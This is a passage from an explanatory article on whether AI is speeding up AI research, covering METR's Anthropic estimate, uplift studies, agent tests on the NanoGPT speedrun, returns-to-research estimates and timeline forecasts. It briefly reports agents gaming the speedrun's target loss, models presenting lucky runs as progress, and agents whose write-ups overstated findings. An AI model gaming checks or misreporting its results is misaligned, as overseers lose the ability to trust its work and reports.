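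This is a good reason not to treat the 80% as the effect of AI alone. But the 44% assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the gain in productivity, and the company has not published the figures that would confirm this. If chips were too scarce, or too valuable for serving customers, the increase would have been smaller and AI's share larger. The effect of the extra compute might also count as part of AI's contribution, since in this argument Anthropic buys that compute because AI made it more useful.

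The split matters more for future progress than for the current rate. If much of the acceleration needs extra research compute, a company can't keep accelerating just by using better AI. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so companies can't all triple their research compute every year for long. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

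### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, individual researchers would be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labor. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Because several months at the higher pace have used up the easiest ideas, Cotra roughly estimates that labor must now be 10 times as effective. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times.

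Self-reports are weak evidence, and other measurements are hard to compare with them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this means productivity more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

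An experiment with a fixed task avoids having to guess how much value a line of code adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared participants randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a script for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But it was a pilot with a single coding task, and coding is the kind of work where AI helps most.

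### Doubts about benchmarks as a measure of research

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the longest task AI can complete with an 80% chance of success. One converts index scores into METR's measure of task length, and the other uses records of work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the lengths predicted from index scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By the first method, the best models on September 1 should have managed 26.7-hour tasks, 133 times as long as OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

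Even with a large gap of this kind, METR's growth rate would still be correct if benchmarks exaggerated ability by the same factor every year. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubled pace on the index would correspond to a smaller increase in useful ability.

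OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of Naam's figures for the company, gives a more mixed account. It reports that coding agents are speeding up AI research but still perform unevenly. An agent that often fails can still save time if researchers can check its work quickly, so a short task length at 80% reliability does not rule out a large speed-up. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable records, and calls the company irresponsible for redacting METR's best evidence.

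### Whether AI can improve training by itself

In July 2026, METR published a direct test of whether AI can find more efficient training methods. The study is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that Gundlach used to measure algorithmic progress, and compares how much improvement AI agents and people achieve for the same money. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

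METR first estimated the cost of human labor. Two of the most prolific contestants described the time they had spent on six records, and an AI model estimated the effort behind the others from the code. Together these suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

Six AI models then tried to improve the record from March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running experiments on 32 chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated tests showed that they had only picked out lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have improved the record by about 4%.

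The contest's maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the changes from these two models, including a better way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs. Many of the others were small adjustments to settings that would not help other models. Some exploited the contest's target loss, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the network reached it.

The expenditure horizon depends strongly on the uncertain human cost:

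| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These results may understate the agents' ability. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would reduce this. The starting record also included improvements that earlier AI systems had found, so some of the ideas easiest for AI to find had already been used. Still, METR thinks a cheaper setup probably wouldn't raise the largest speed-up the agents found, and concludes that AI working alone had little effect on progress in this contest.

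In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method rather than make small improvements to an efficient system (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents tried to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published that method so recently that the tested models had no information about it. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their findings.

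One invention is a small sample, and a researcher given the same task might also fail to find something equally good. A broader test from Scale AI had a similar result. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) scores agents on 45 research tasks by how much of the gap they close between a working baseline and the best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. The pre-training scores may make the models look weaker than they are. If the best possible score on those tasks is a loss of zero, nobody could close the whole gap, because part of the loss can't be removed.

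These results are evidence against the idea that AI is already finding large efficiency gains on its own. They are consistent with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where people choose the direction and AI does much of the work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

### The returns to research effort

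Whether faster research leads to still faster research depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists and forecasters summarize this with a parameter r, the returns to research effort:

training efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency also doubled the amount of research it could do each month, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The threshold is therefore 1, with progress accelerating if r is higher and slowing down if it is lower. For example, each doubling would take 29% less time than the one before if r were 2, and twice as long if r were 0.5.

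Past data give an estimate of r, which is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in cumulative research effort. The assumed efficiency gain can therefore decide which side of the threshold r falls on:

| Yearly growth in cumulative research effort | r if efficiency grows 3× a year | r if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 | 3.3 |
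| 4× | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 12× | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year instead of 3, r is multiplied by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, regardless of how fast research effort grows. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says the change should raise estimates of r "several-fold", which is somewhat more than this formula gives. Some existing estimates are below 1 and others are above it, and most assume the threefold rate. If the tenfold rate applies only to recent years, combining it with the growth in research effort over a longer period would overestimate r.

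Accounting for larger training runs, by contrast, lowers the estimate of r, because part of the measured gain comes from scale, as in Davidson's comparison of old and new budgets. If larger runs produced half of a tenfold annual gain, measured logarithmically, research would account for only a 3.2-fold gain a year, and r would fall almost to its old value. After weighing both corrections, Ho considers a runaway acceleration less likely than he did before. He gives roughly a 15% chance to an extreme version in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in one year.

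Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts a 60% chance on acceleration once AI can fully automate AI research. Forethought also guesses that efficiency could then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

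METR's speedrun data are rare direct evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. The human effort behind each 1% improvement stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This would suggest high returns to research, but METR doubts that the effort would stay stable over a wider range, and its estimates of past effort are very rough.

### How forecasters used METR's estimate

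The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is close to the figure from METR's numbers on a logarithmic scale, where 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

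The group mainly wants to know when AI could replace human AI researchers. Its milestone is an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human team without AI. The forecasters estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
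| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The February date comes from a model in which automation speeds up further automation. The date moves later when the group also requires the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2 times.

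Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for 44% of a doubling, the speed-up due to AI is a factor of 2^0.44, or 1.36. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, and 80% of that came from AI, the speed-up is 1.4^0.8, or 1.31. Both are only slightly above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.
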